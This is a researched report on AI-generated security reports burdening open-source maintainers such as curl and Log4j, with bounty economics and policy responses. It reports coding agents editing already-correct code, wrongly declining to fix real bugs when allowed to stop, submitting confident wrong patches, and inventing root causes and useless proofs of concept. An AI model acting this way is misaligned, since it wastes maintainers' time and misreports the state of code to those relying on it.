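Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug made practically no difference, and the same instruction made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Adding that the agent could report that there was no bug and stop did help. In about 80% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that the bug was already fixed, with or without this addition, but it left the code alone much more often with it. Many of the needless changes therefore came after the agent had worked out that the report was out of date. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

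Permission to stop helps agents reject false reports, but it can also make them reject more true ones, at least when a failed fix makes the bug look solved. In 150 test cases, somebody had applied an incorrect fix and the bug still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no changes in 71% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81% and 94%. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the permission made no clear difference to how many the agents solved.

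Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of the test with a simpler agent, 50 times with each of four models. The models edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate.

Mehta also gave the models real bugs and ran each task five times. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and every patch was wrong. The wrong patches for a task tended to be similar, so the model was repeating the same misunderstanding. Asking one model five times whether a flaw is real, and getting the same answer each time, therefore doesn't provide five independent confirmations.

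Newer models still seem to find fault with sound code. Wynter asked agents to review the five sound pull requests and fix any problems the changes introduced. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left the code alone in 9 of 25 runs, while the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in every run. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, and the instruction may have encouraged them to look for something to fix. Some of their edits may also have been harmless tidying, so these results don't measure how often the agents invented flaws.

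None of these experiments used a report with invented evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues, like Mehta, used old bug reports that had once been true and referred to real code. An agent might find it easier to reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, since a search would show that it's missing. But the agent might instead write the missing function, and these results don't rule that out.

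### Models as judges of incoming reports

Projects could use a model to screen reports before an engineer reads them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Reviewers' Lens* on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which 1,400 were invalid. They asked GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to classify each report as valid or invalid, and trained RoBERTa, a smaller, older model, on past reports to do the same.

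GPT-5 correctly classified about 82% of the 1,989 reports in the test set, while accepting every report would have been correct for 86%. It caught about 77 of the roughly 280 invalid reports (27.5%) and wrongly rejected about 150 valid ones. DeepSeek's model caught 44% of the invalid reports and the trained RoBERTa caught 42.5%, but RoBERTa rejected far fewer valid reports than GPT-5 or DeepSeek's model.

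GPT-5 had only the text of each report and didn't read the source code or run a proof of concept, so it had to rely largely on how convincing the report sounded. Maintainers could no longer rely on that once AI tools began to write well.

GPT-5 did much better when it had examples to compare. For reports about leaked information, the researchers collected past reports with the reasons for rejection, and gave GPT-5 up to three similar ones alongside each new report. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29.3% to 85.6%, and it also accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Giving it only a list of the systems each programme covers barely helped it catch invalid reports and made it reject more valid ones.

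The effect on a busy project would again depend on what share of its reports describe real vulnerabilities. Suppose that curl receives 100 reports, 15 of which describe real vulnerabilities, and that GPT-5 makes errors at the same rates as in the study. Without examples, GPT-5 would pass about 14 of those 15 reports and 62 of the other 85. An engineer would still have to read 76 reports, and only 18% of them would describe real vulnerabilities, barely more than the original 15%. With examples, GPT-5 would pass about 13 of the 15 and 12 of the others. The engineer would have to read only about 25 reports, but the project would miss about two real vulnerabilities.

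The improved figures may not apply elsewhere, because they cover one kind of vulnerability and not the memory errors that many of curl's invented reports describe. A project also needs a well-organised record of past rejections to supply examples, and examples will help less with an invented flaw unlike any in that record.

The human verdicts that served as the answer key aren't perfect either. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes, and in about 60% of them the reporter with the higher reputation had the better outcome. In one pair, an experienced reporter and a newcomer described the same weakness with nearly the same proof of concept, but only the experienced reporter's report was accepted. The two reports went to different organisations, though, which may have faced different risks. Reputation may bias reviewers, but experienced reporters may also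 write better reports.

A model with access to the code can check claims against it as well as judge the prose. Liu and Gao cite earlier work in which coding agents filtered out most of the false alarms from security scanners, with some risk of dismissing real vulnerabilities. Their own experiment suggests that checking each claim separately helps. A separate request to the model compared every note with the code, and the auditor then saw which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Telling the model to be sceptical had seemed to work even better at first, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on new data.

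*PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that frontier coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, and it uses a stricter judge. Under its instructions, the judging agent cannot confirm a finding from a working proof of concept alone. It must also establish that the fault is reachable and consider how the program is meant to behave. To reject a finding, it must point to specific code, and it should correct a wrong line number rather than reject the finding because of it.

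The agent also may not reject a finding merely because it couldn't build a proof of concept. It can confirm the finding by reasoning about the code, but must then mark its confidence as low. This avoids discarding real flaws that are hard to trigger, but an engineer who receives such a finding still has to determine whether it is true.

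## What a false report costs the people who check it

In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that every report to curl's security team occupied three or four of its seven members for half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, so the eight reports that had arrived in the previous week would have taken 12 to 96 person-hours. Stenberg works on curl full time and said he could waste three hours and still have time for other things. His colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all of that time.

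Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, gave a similar range in March 2026. He said reports become burdensome if each takes a maintainer two to eight unbudgeted hours, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, a 2026 interview, Stenberg put each piece of AI slop at "a couple of hours of work". His October 2026 slides give "hours to days per issue", but that includes true reports. All of these figures are impressions or rules of thumb rather than measured times.

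They seem to conflict with Stenberg's remark that he can dismiss the worst reports within minutes. Both can be true if a few reports take most of the time. Suppose a team receives ten false reports. Eight are obviously false and take ten minutes each, and two are plausible and take six person-hours each. Together they take about 13 person-hours, and the two plausible ones account for 90% of that. A filter that caught only the eight obvious ones would save the team 80 minutes.

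Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that even a false positive can take a lot of work, because a plausible report may need full triage before anyone can reject it. Larson, quoted in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, similarly complained that invented reports look legitimate at first glance, so refuting them takes time.

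AI reports also take longer to check because they are long, whereas most bad reports from humans used to be only a few lines, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025). In a mailing-list exchange of 31 July 2026, archived by Openwall (2026), the developer Collin Funk complained that a large portion of AI submissions were needlessly verbose and tended to exaggerate the security implications of bugs. The person who replied agreed wholeheartedly, although he thought the share of slop was falling.

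### A $315 scan and $128,000 of labour

Stenberg's October slides also quote a calculation from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. Contrast used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to triage them. Contrast assumes a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, so triage would cost roughly $128,000, about 400 times the scan fee.

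The multiplication is right, but the half hour is an assumption, so the total is a projection. Contrast acknowledges that many of the findings aren't worth triaging. It looked into two that the scanner had called critical, both reported as ways for an attacker to insert commands into a database query. Contrast dismissed the first after "a quick investigation" because the program already passed its data safely. In the second, the flagged text was a constant that no user could change. If the average finding took five minutes, the labour would cost about $21,000. If the engineer spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 high-severity findings and ignored the rest, it would cost $36,000.

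Contrast also has a commercial reason to make such scans look expensive. It sells tools that monitor applications while they run, and the article recommends that kind of monitoring.

When Contrast ran the same scanner three times on a smaller application, only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared every time. A team that scans every week would therefore keep getting new findings even if the code hadn't changed. Contrast also asked a panel of three AI models to judge 523 findings. The panel confirmed 14.9% and left 57% for further analysis, so engineers would still have had to look at almost three-quarters of the list. Half of the findings that survived the panel were false positives.

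Pesoli and colleagues, who have ties to the companies Bynario and Vanta, made a similar calculation for Anthropic's work on Firefox. Anthropic submitted 112 reports and announced 22 confirmed vulnerabilities from them. If checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours, and an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability. They present this as a test of how much the assumptions matter, not as a measurement. Some of the other 90 reports may have described ordinary bugs.

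By the same method, curl's bounties were worth less than the labour of checking reports. curl paid just over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report and a confirmed rate of 5%, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability, worth about $2,200 to $17,300 at Contrast's $72 an hour. At the old confirmed rate of 15%, the labour would have been a third as much. Most of the team were volunteers, so the project was never billed for this time.

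### What companies have measured

There is no good public measurement of how much time employees lose to false findings from AI tools. The nearest figure comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent and concerns older scanners that don't use AI. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Tencent's developers said in interviews that they needed about ten minutes to examine an alarm. A second reviewer rechecked alarms that looked false, so a false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes. More than 90% of the alarms were false.

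At Tencent's figure, checking Contrast's 3,560 findings would cost $43,000 to $85,000 in labour. That may be a fairer estimate for a company checking its own code. Tencent's developers don't have to argue with an outside reporter or worry about a disclosure deadline, so their ten minutes is a poor guide to how long a maintainer spends on a report like the HTTP/3 one.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many false alarms an AI tool raised, but not how long engineers spent checking them. The tool writes tests that are meant to fail if a proposed code change contains a bug. The researchers picked out 41 suspected bugs from 22,126 generated tests and sent them to engineers, who confirmed eight. Four of those would have led to serious failures. Engineers may well accept 33 unconfirmed alarms to prevent four serious failures, but that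 depends on whether each alarm took five minutes or an afternoon to check.

Companies also use AI to diagnose faults in running systems, where a false finding can interrupt the engineer on call. In the benchmark study *Causely* (2026), the coding agent Codex was asked for the root cause of an incident when nothing was wrong. It found old connection errors in the logs of a shop's checkout service and blamed them on the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier. An engineer who received that explanation would have been checking real log entries for a fault that didn't exist. But the study tested a commercial product designed to prevent such mistakes, and it doesn't show how often they interrupt anyone at work.

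Published results from live systems mostly report savings. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, the average time engineers took to locate the cause of a failure fell from 52 minutes to 11.8 after they got the AI tool described in *KRCA* (2026). The tool correctly diagnosed 82% of 483 incidents. The average doesn't show how long engineers spent following its wrong diagnoses in the other 87 or so.

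*Bian Que* (2026) reports an even larger reduction in alerts. Before the system was introduced, 80 of every 100 alerts that engineers received needed no action. Afterwards, they received about 25 alerts for every 100 they had received before, and roughly four of those 25 needed no action. Part of the improvement came from blocking unstable software releases before they could set off alerts. Both studies are before-and-after comparisons of a company's own system, but they are reason enough not to assume that AI tools always add to engineers' workload.

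| Source | Time per report or finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stenberg, July 2025 | 1.5 to 12 person-hours | Estimate for curl's whole team |
| Robinson, in Axios | 2 to 8 hours | Supposition about one maintainer |
| RedMonk interview | "a couple of hours" | Stenberg's estimate for AI slop |
| Pesoli and colleagues | 0.5 to 2 hours | Assumption |
| Contrast Security | 0.5 hours | Assumption |
| *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* | 10 to 20 minutes | Interviews about older scanners |

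### Why a backlog appears suddenly

A team can handle a growing number of reports for months and then fall behind within a few weeks. Suppose it has 20 hours a week to check reports, and each report takes three hours. Four reports a week take 12 hours, which leaves eight to spare. Eight reports take 24 hours, so the team falls four hours further behind every week. After three months it has 52 hours of unfinished work, or about 17 reports.

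A backlog can build before the team runs out of hours, because reports don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, reports arrive at random and vary in how long they take. If they take up a fraction *u* of the team's time, the average number waiting or in progress is *u*/(1 − *u*). An increase from four reports a week to six, or 50%, raises *u* from 0.6 to 0.9 and the average from 1.5 reports to nine, which is six times as many.

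Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated a more elaborate version for company computer networks. Backlogs again grew rapidly once discoveries that needed action arrived faster than staff could handle them. False reports bring a team to that point sooner because checking them takes hours that staff could spend on real ones.

If, after three months, the team in the example went back to four reports a week, it would still need six and a half weeks to clear the 52-hour queue with its eight spare hours a week. Meanwhile, other people can find and report the same unfixed flaws. Stenberg warns reporters that their submission may duplicate one the project has already received seven times.

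Maintainers could handle somewhat more reports by using AI themselves. Liu and colleagues found signs of AI use in 3.40% of maintainers' replies to bug reports in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024. That is still too little to make much difference to most report queues.

### Log4j's maintainers ration their time

Log4j is a logging library for Java programs. In 2021 a vulnerability in it left servers around the world open to attack, so its maintainers have good reason to take security reports seriously. Between July 2024 and November 2025 they received 32 reports through their bug bounty, which led them to publish three vulnerabilities. In the three months to the end of February 2026 they received 50, nearly nine times the earlier monthly rate.

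In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, ppkarwasz (2026), one of the maintainers, called this "effectively a denial-of-service situation". He wrote that the new reports were overwhelmingly AI-generated and that perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate problem. In the same three months, the community opened only about 20 ordinary bug reports against Log4j. At Robinson's figure of two to eight hours each, the 50 security reports would have taken volunteers 100 to 400 hours, or roughly 8 to 31 hours a week.

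ppkarwasz proposed that each member of the project's management committee decide how much time to give to these reports. He would spend no more than 20% of his own Log4j time on them. Maintainers would quickly sort new reports into "serious" and "questionable", and deal with the serious ones first. The questionable ones might wait weeks or months.

A limit like this protects the rest of a maintainer's work but doesn't shorten the queue. A volunteer with ten hours a week for Log4j would have two for security reports, enough to check one a week at Robinson's lower estimate or one a month at his higher one. About four reports were arriving each week, so the pile of questionable ones would keep growing unless several maintainers set aside similar amounts of time or could reject most reports at a glance.

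Some evidence suggests that doing the most serious work first is worthwhile. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) analysed issue records from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j and many other projects. Severity predicted how quickly an issue would be resolved only slightly better than chance. In Stucke's model, putting severe issues first cut the time critical ones spent in the queue by 227 days, without extra staff.

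That result depends on knowing which issues are severe. A new report comes with only the reporter's opinion of its severity, and people who want a bounty have a reason to overstate it. curl used to pay up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and Stenberg said at FOSDEM that this was why every report was labelled critical. Log4j's maintainers therefore have to judge severity quickly, before they have investigated. If they underrate a true report, it goes into the slow queue. If it waits there for months, the embargo may run out, and the reporter may publish the vulnerability before anyone at the project has read about it.

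### Delayed work, exhaustion and suspicion

Teams usually handle security reports before anything else, so a false one is more disruptive than an ordinary false bug report. Open Source Security describes how a team may drop all its other work to investigate a possible critical flaw. ppkarwasz wrote partly to explain why public activity on Log4j and its two sister projects had slowed since December. Security reports were taking up the maintainers' time, but the reports were private, so the projects looked neglected to outsiders.

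When the curl project took a break from vulnerability reports in July 2026, it also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. Users had to wait two more weeks for every fix in that release, including those unrelated to security.

Several maintainers have given personal accounts of exhaustion. When Stenberg ended curl's bounty, he wrote that slop took a serious mental toll and was "hampering our will to live". James Ranson, who maintains Trickster, a smaller project, told Axios that he and others were "all just praying" not to become the next target. No study has measured how many maintainers have cut back or quit because of false reports, and many were overworked before AI tools arrived.

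Valid reports can cause this strain too. Stenberg's most worrying account dates from May 2026, when most of curl's reports were good. He already worked 50 hours in a typical week and was now working more, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He had earlier complained that slop wasted effort, but now he felt obliged to fix real flaws in software that runs on billions of devices, and more reports arrived before he could finish.

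Repeated false reports also make maintainers suspicious of strangers. By January 2026 Stenberg had begun to feel that many reporters were acting in bad faith, and curl was promising to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted AI slop. ITPro's article repeats advice to treat low-quality AI reports as if they were malicious. An honest beginner who trusted a chatbot would be treated the same as someone acting in bad faith. Some people who find a real flaw may decide not to risk reporting it, though nobody can count how many.

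### Why maintainers can't ignore reports

A team that stopped reading AI reports would save all these hours, but it would also miss real vulnerabilities and leave them open for someone else to find. One example is the HIGH-severity upload flaw that Anthropic reported to curl in September 2026.

Maintainers can't just drop trivial vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers discussed dismissing all LOW-severity ones, but reporters could still get CVEs for them through the appeals process. Users would then have to respond to those CVEs, and Stenberg has heard of people whose contracts require them to address such alerts within a set number of business days. It is better for people who know the code to describe the flaw than for someone who doesn't.

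A reporter who won't accept a correct rejection can appeal it, which adds work for the team and can prolong a closed case for months. In the dispute over host names that begin with a dot, curl had fixed the bug in December 2025, two months before the reporter went to MITRE. *A CVE dispute* recounts that MITRE asked curl for its reasoning in February, May and June. Each time, the team sent practically the same answer with a link to the same public discussion. The replies can't have taken long to write, but MITRE didn't agree with curl until 134 days after first getting in touch.

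### Whether accurate reports now cost more

Stenberg wrote in his October slides that higher-quality reports take more time. If so, projects like curl may now spend more hours on accurate reports than on false ones, depending on how many of each they receive and how long each kind takes. If only one report in five is accurate, for example, accurate reports take more time in total only if each takes more than four times as long as a false one.

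| Project and definition of "accurate" | Accurate share | Accurate reports cost more in total if each takes at least |
|---|---|---|
| curl in 2026, vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs | about 58% | 0.7 times as long as a false one |
| curl in 2026, vulnerabilities only | about 15% | 5.7 times as long |
| Log4j, December 2025 to February 2026 | about 5% | 19 times as long |

If every report that leads to a fix counts as accurate, accurate reports very probably take more of the curl team's time in total than false ones. The team has to check both kinds, but only the accurate ones also need a fix, and an advisory if they describe a vulnerability. False reports would have to take about 1.4 times as long as accurate ones, on average, to take more time overall. That could happen only if the accurate reports were unusually simple or the false ones unusually persuasive.

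If only confirmed vulnerabilities count, the answer is less clear. A team that needed two hours to reject a report would have to spend more than 11 hours on each vulnerability. That is possible, since Stenberg gives a range of hours to days, but he also says that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

The claim is almost certainly wrong for Log4j that winter. If its maintainers took two hours to reject a report, each of the few legitimate ones would have had to take 38 hours for the claim to hold, and ppkarwasz described those as minor. The share of a project's own reports that are confirmed is therefore a better guide to how its maintainers spend their time than curl's experience is.

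As Stenberg wrote in May, every reported problem means a fixed one, while time spent on a false report usually leaves the code unchanged. But valid reports can also overwhelm a small project. He told RedMonk that the developers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, had received so many from one large technology company that the reports became a burden.

Some accurate reports are hardly worth the effort. Stenberg says AI models now find flaws that appear only with bizarre combinations of curl's options, which nobody is likely to use. The code may be quick to fix, but a CVE still means extra work for curl and its users. "We save no users" by issuing one, he wrote in October 2026. He intends to refuse more such claims when they don't put any user or existing application at risk.

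## What happened when projects changed their rules for reports

Between May 2025 and October 2026, curl changed its rules for security reports five times, and GitHub, Google, Apple and others tightened theirs. AI tools were improving throughout, so changes that followed a new rule are weak evidence of its effect. Ending payments at curl may have helped stop invented findings, but it can't explain why people began reporting several times as many real vulnerabilities. Most of the new rules also turn away some people who have found a real vulnerability.

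### Questions, bans and ridicule

Within two days of receiving the faked HTTP/3 report in May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting to curl through HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI. Anyone who had used it could expect a stream of follow-up questions to test for "actual intelligence" (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The team would also instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop.

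Asking reporters whether they had used AI gave them a reason to lie, because admitting it led to extra questions, and the admissions soon stopped. Bans were no more effective, because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but that does little to deter someone who has just joined. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that public ridicule worked to some degree but not well enough to end the reports. curl's monthly report volume more than doubled in the months after the announcement, though it might have grown even faster without the new rules.

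When Stenberg announced the question, he had never seen a valid security report made with AI's help, so a complete ban on AI would have seemed harmless to curl. By December, AI tools were finding some of curl's real vulnerabilities, and the ban would have kept those reports out.

### curl stops paying and moves twice

The curl project received seven HackerOne reports within sixteen hours at the start of one week in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and curl had already received twenty reports that year, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January and wrote in its new policy that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

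curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so anything that happened next could have been due to either change. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. Before the month was over he had changed his mind, and wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". He wondered whether careless reporters had simply not found the new address yet.

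GitHub didn't suit the curl team. It e-mailed them the full text of each secret report, and they couldn't turn this off. They also couldn't publish rejected reports, label slop, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

Curl's return to its old reporting channel in March was a better test than its move to GitHub, because it restored the channel without restoring payments for reports. If the move had only made curl harder to find for people sending invented findings, those findings should have returned in March. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but Stenberg said slop was no longer a problem. The most likely explanations are therefore the end of payments and better tools.

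### Whether money or better tools improved the reports

Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, and their report volumes stayed flat. This suggests that payment alone doesn't cause a surge in reports, but the volumes don't show how many of the reports were true. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* says that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and exceeded what the team could handle over the holidays. Node then restricted who could report, so it isn't an example of a project that changed nothing in 2026.

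SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new submissions in 2026. Other projects that relied on it may have lost their rewards just as the reports they received were improving.

Linux and Firefox, which also noticed the improvement, are better comparisons because curl's rule change didn't affect them. Firefox was also still paying bounties, so reports could improve without a project abolishing its bounty. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* raised the standard for quality and novelty in March 2026 but made only minimal changes to the reporting process.

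The number of real vulnerabilities reported is even stronger evidence that the tools improved. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. At the April 2026 rate, curl would receive about 200 reports in the time it took to receive 100 in 2025, and about 30 of them would describe real vulnerabilities. Refusing to pay for reports can make people send fewer, but it can't help them find six times as many vulnerabilities.

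Reports that did not describe vulnerabilities also increased, from about 95 to 170 in the same comparison, so ending payments didn't reduce the number of reports that curl's team had to reject or reclassify. Invented findings did nearly disappear, and ending payments may have contributed to that.

Several paid programmes fared worse. In March, when curl's reports were improving, Google's open-source reward team complained that many AI-generated submissions included hallucinations about how to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The software company Elastic, which used to receive 600 to 850 bounty reports a year, says that AI-generated reports increased hugely in the first half of 2026 and that the proportion worth reading fell. A grants programme for the cryptocurrency Zcash explained in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty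 Program* that its bounty was attracting more and more duplicate and speculative submissions.

HackerOne's figures are mixed evidence on whether better tools have improved reports. Submissions across its platform grew by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. That share should have risen if better tools had improved reports everywhere. But the platform covers company websites as well as open-source code, and a steady share of a much larger total means many more real findings.

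Ending payments probably discouraged some people from sending invented findings, but the timing makes it impossible to say how many. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's account of the surge, dates it to the release of more advanced models in February 2026, just after curl stopped paying.

### Why a bad report can pay

Someone whose report has a 1% chance of earning $500 gains $5 on average by sending it, minus their costs. When an AI tool writes the report, those costs can be close to zero.

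The database company Turso paid $1,000 for confirmed bugs that corrupted data, until AI submissions led it to stop. In its announcement, quoted in *AI Spam Submissions Killed Turso's $1,000 Bug Bounty Program*, Turso said a report took the sender "perhaps a minute" and the company hours. At a minute per report, a 1% chance of $500 would earn the sender $300 an hour on average. Even an honest sender can have reason to submit reports without checking whether they are true.

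Better tools increase this incentive. If they raised the chance of success from 1% to 15%, the same report would be worth $75. The project would get more real findings for its money, but it would also have to read all the other reports that the higher expected reward attracted.

Suppose a reporter pays a deposit *D* and loses it if the project rejects the report. If the report has a probability *p* of earning a reward *R*, the average gain, ignoring other costs, is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*D*. With a 1% chance of a $500 reward, a deposit of $5.05 reduces the average gain to zero.

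Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* suggests a deposit of about $100. The table applies both deposits to rewards close to what curl paid at its four severity levels. The last column gives the chance of success at which a reporter would break even with a $100 deposit.

| Reward | Average value of a 1% chance | Deposit that cancels it | Break-even chance with a $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
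| $500 (LOW) | $5 | $5.05 | 16.7% |
| $2,500 (MEDIUM) | $25 | $25.25 | 3.8% |
| $5,000 (HIGH) | $50 | $50.51 | 2.0% |
| $10,000 (CRITICAL) | $100 | $101.01 | 1.0% |

A $100 deposit would remove nearly all the profit from submitting reports that have little chance of earning the top reward, but it is too high for minor flaws. A reporter with a 15% chance of being right, which was curl's average before 2025, would lose $10 on average by reporting a LOW-severity flaw. Cohen would therefore refund people who were mistaken but had made an honest effort. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and Cohen accepts that a plain fee may be necessary if those decisions cause too many arguments.

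A reader commenting under Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug. Reporters would make money only if more than half of their reports were real bugs.

These sums include only money. A CVE that credits the reporter is also valuable to a student or a security company, which may be one reason curl's unpaid programme receives more reports than the paid one did.

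### Objections to fees, and one project that charges

Stenberg objected in July 2025 that a fee, even a refundable one, seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it. In January 2026 he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, and that refunds and disputed payments would give maintainers more work. A fee would also stop some people who had found real flaws from reporting them. He thought dropping the bounty was the better solution but did not rule out fees later.

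His last objection is strongest for an unpaid programme like curl's, where a volunteer who had found a real flaw would risk money with no chance of a reward. An amount a professional in a rich country would hardly notice could also deter a student in a poorer one.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, does charge for reports. Before submitting one, people have to destroy a small amount of Ethereum's currency, and they get no refund even if the report is true. This avoids most of the administration that worried Stenberg, because the people likely to report flaws in Ethereum already know how to send the currency and the foundation never has to handle it.

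Besides paying the charge, submitters must include a working proof of concept. The foundation discards any report without one and does not reply. Someone who had found a real flaw but couldn't build a proof of concept would lose the payment and might never learn why.

### Demanding a working proof of concept

In May 2026 GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. If a reporter writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm but doesn't demonstrate it, GitHub treats the report as incomplete. Reporters who send problems from its published list of exclusions may lose reputation on HackerOne. For findings that lead to a small fix but pose no significant risk, GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of cash. GitHub doesn't object to researchers using AI as long as they check the result.

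The queue was still growing in July, when GitHub (2026) announced further restrictions. It might have grown even faster without the May rule, since HackerOne's total volume rose by 22% from the second quarter to the third. GitHub hasn't published the number of reports it rejected for lacking a proof of concept, which would show how much effect the rule had.

A strict requirement to show real exploitation can exclude serious flaws that are hard to exploit. To run code through curl's HIGH-severity upload flaw, an attacker needed the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes and the program's memory to be arranged in a particular way, and then had room for only about 23 bytes. The most likely result of an attack was a crash, and a finder less skilled than Luna Tong might have managed only that. A project with this requirement could then have rejected the report, even though the flaw was one of curl's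 worst in years.

In March, Google demanded stronger proof, such as reproducing the fault in OSS-Fuzz, its service for fuzzing open-source programs. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but can easily miss bugs that don't cause them, such as the one that made curl accept the wrong security certificate. If Google had required OSS-Fuzz for every report, such bugs would have been much harder to report.

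A proof of concept that runs may still not prove a vulnerability. Coinspeaker's *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security* describes examples from the Ethereum Foundation security team's use of AI agents on Ethereum's code. Some crashes occurred only in a debug build, a version of the program meant for developers. Some proofs of concept put a value into the program's memory that no outside attacker could have put there. Nikos Baxevanis, who wrote the team's account, noted that an agent produces useless proofs of concept as quickly and confidently as real ones.

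The team accepts a finding only if its reproducer works against the released code and someone other than its author can run it. For reports on the network's main software, the Ethereum Foundation also refuses unit tests, which check one small piece of code in isolation. These conditions would have excluded the cookie report to curl, whose proof of concept never used curl's library.

### Track records and identity checks

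GitHub's July restrictions depend on the reporter's record. Reporters who score too low on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of past reports, get up to four trial submissions. The public programme now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while an invitation-only programme pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 for the same severities. A researcher qualifies for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

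Lower rewards weaken the incentive to guess but don't remove it, since a 1% chance of $250 is still worth an average of $2.50. Limiting the number of attempts does more. If a reporter is limited to four reports, each with a 1% chance of a $5,000 reward, they are worth an average of $200 in total, and the reporter can't continue if all four fail. But someone who can open new accounts can submit four more.

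HackerOne dealt with that loophole between July and September by requiring people to verify their identity before reporting to paid programmes, which should make bans and trial limits harder to evade. Unpaid programmes remain open to everyone, so curl gets little benefit. Researchers who have good reason to stay anonymous, or who have no acceptable identity document, may now be unable to report real flaws to paid programmes.

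Lee writes that the signal-to-noise ratio is improving but doesn't give the ratio. In the same months, HackerOne also began closing simple cases automatically and hired more people, and in October it gave its customers new volume controls, so nobody can tell from its account what the identity checks achieved. Submissions reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, 130% above the same quarter of 2025.

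HackerOne's AI agents now handle close to half of all reports. If the reporter comments on an automatic closure, the case goes back to a person. An experienced researcher will know to comment, but a beginner with a valid finding may take the closure as final.

Node went further than GitHub. It first required a Signal of at least 1.0, and since 19 February 2026 new researchers without a score have had to contact the team through Slack instead of using its HackerOne form. Most reports to curl come from people who are new to the project. Some of them will have a score from reporting elsewhere, but a similar rule at curl would have turned away an unknown number of others at a time when more than half of its reports led to a fix.

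Established researchers can also lose out when a programme treats them like everybody else. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complains in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* that organisations now take far longer to review good reports. He could no longer see himself sending original research to certain programmes he had contributed to for a decade. GitHub's invitation-only tier, which offers faster replies, is meant for researchers like him, but newcomers are paid less and wait longer for answers about the same flaw.

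### Apple's cap on open reports

Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once and added temporary waiting periods, according to HotHardware, citing the *Financial Times*. The Italian security company Bynario then used ChatGPT-5.5 to find more than 50 potential macOS vulnerabilities in three weeks. When Bynario tried to report one that might let an attacker take full control of a Mac through Screen Sharing, Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had reached its limit.

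HotHardware describes the finding as legitimate and quotes an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. Apple later contacted Bynario to review the finding by hand, but that doesn't confirm it. Bynario also benefits from publicity about what its system can find.

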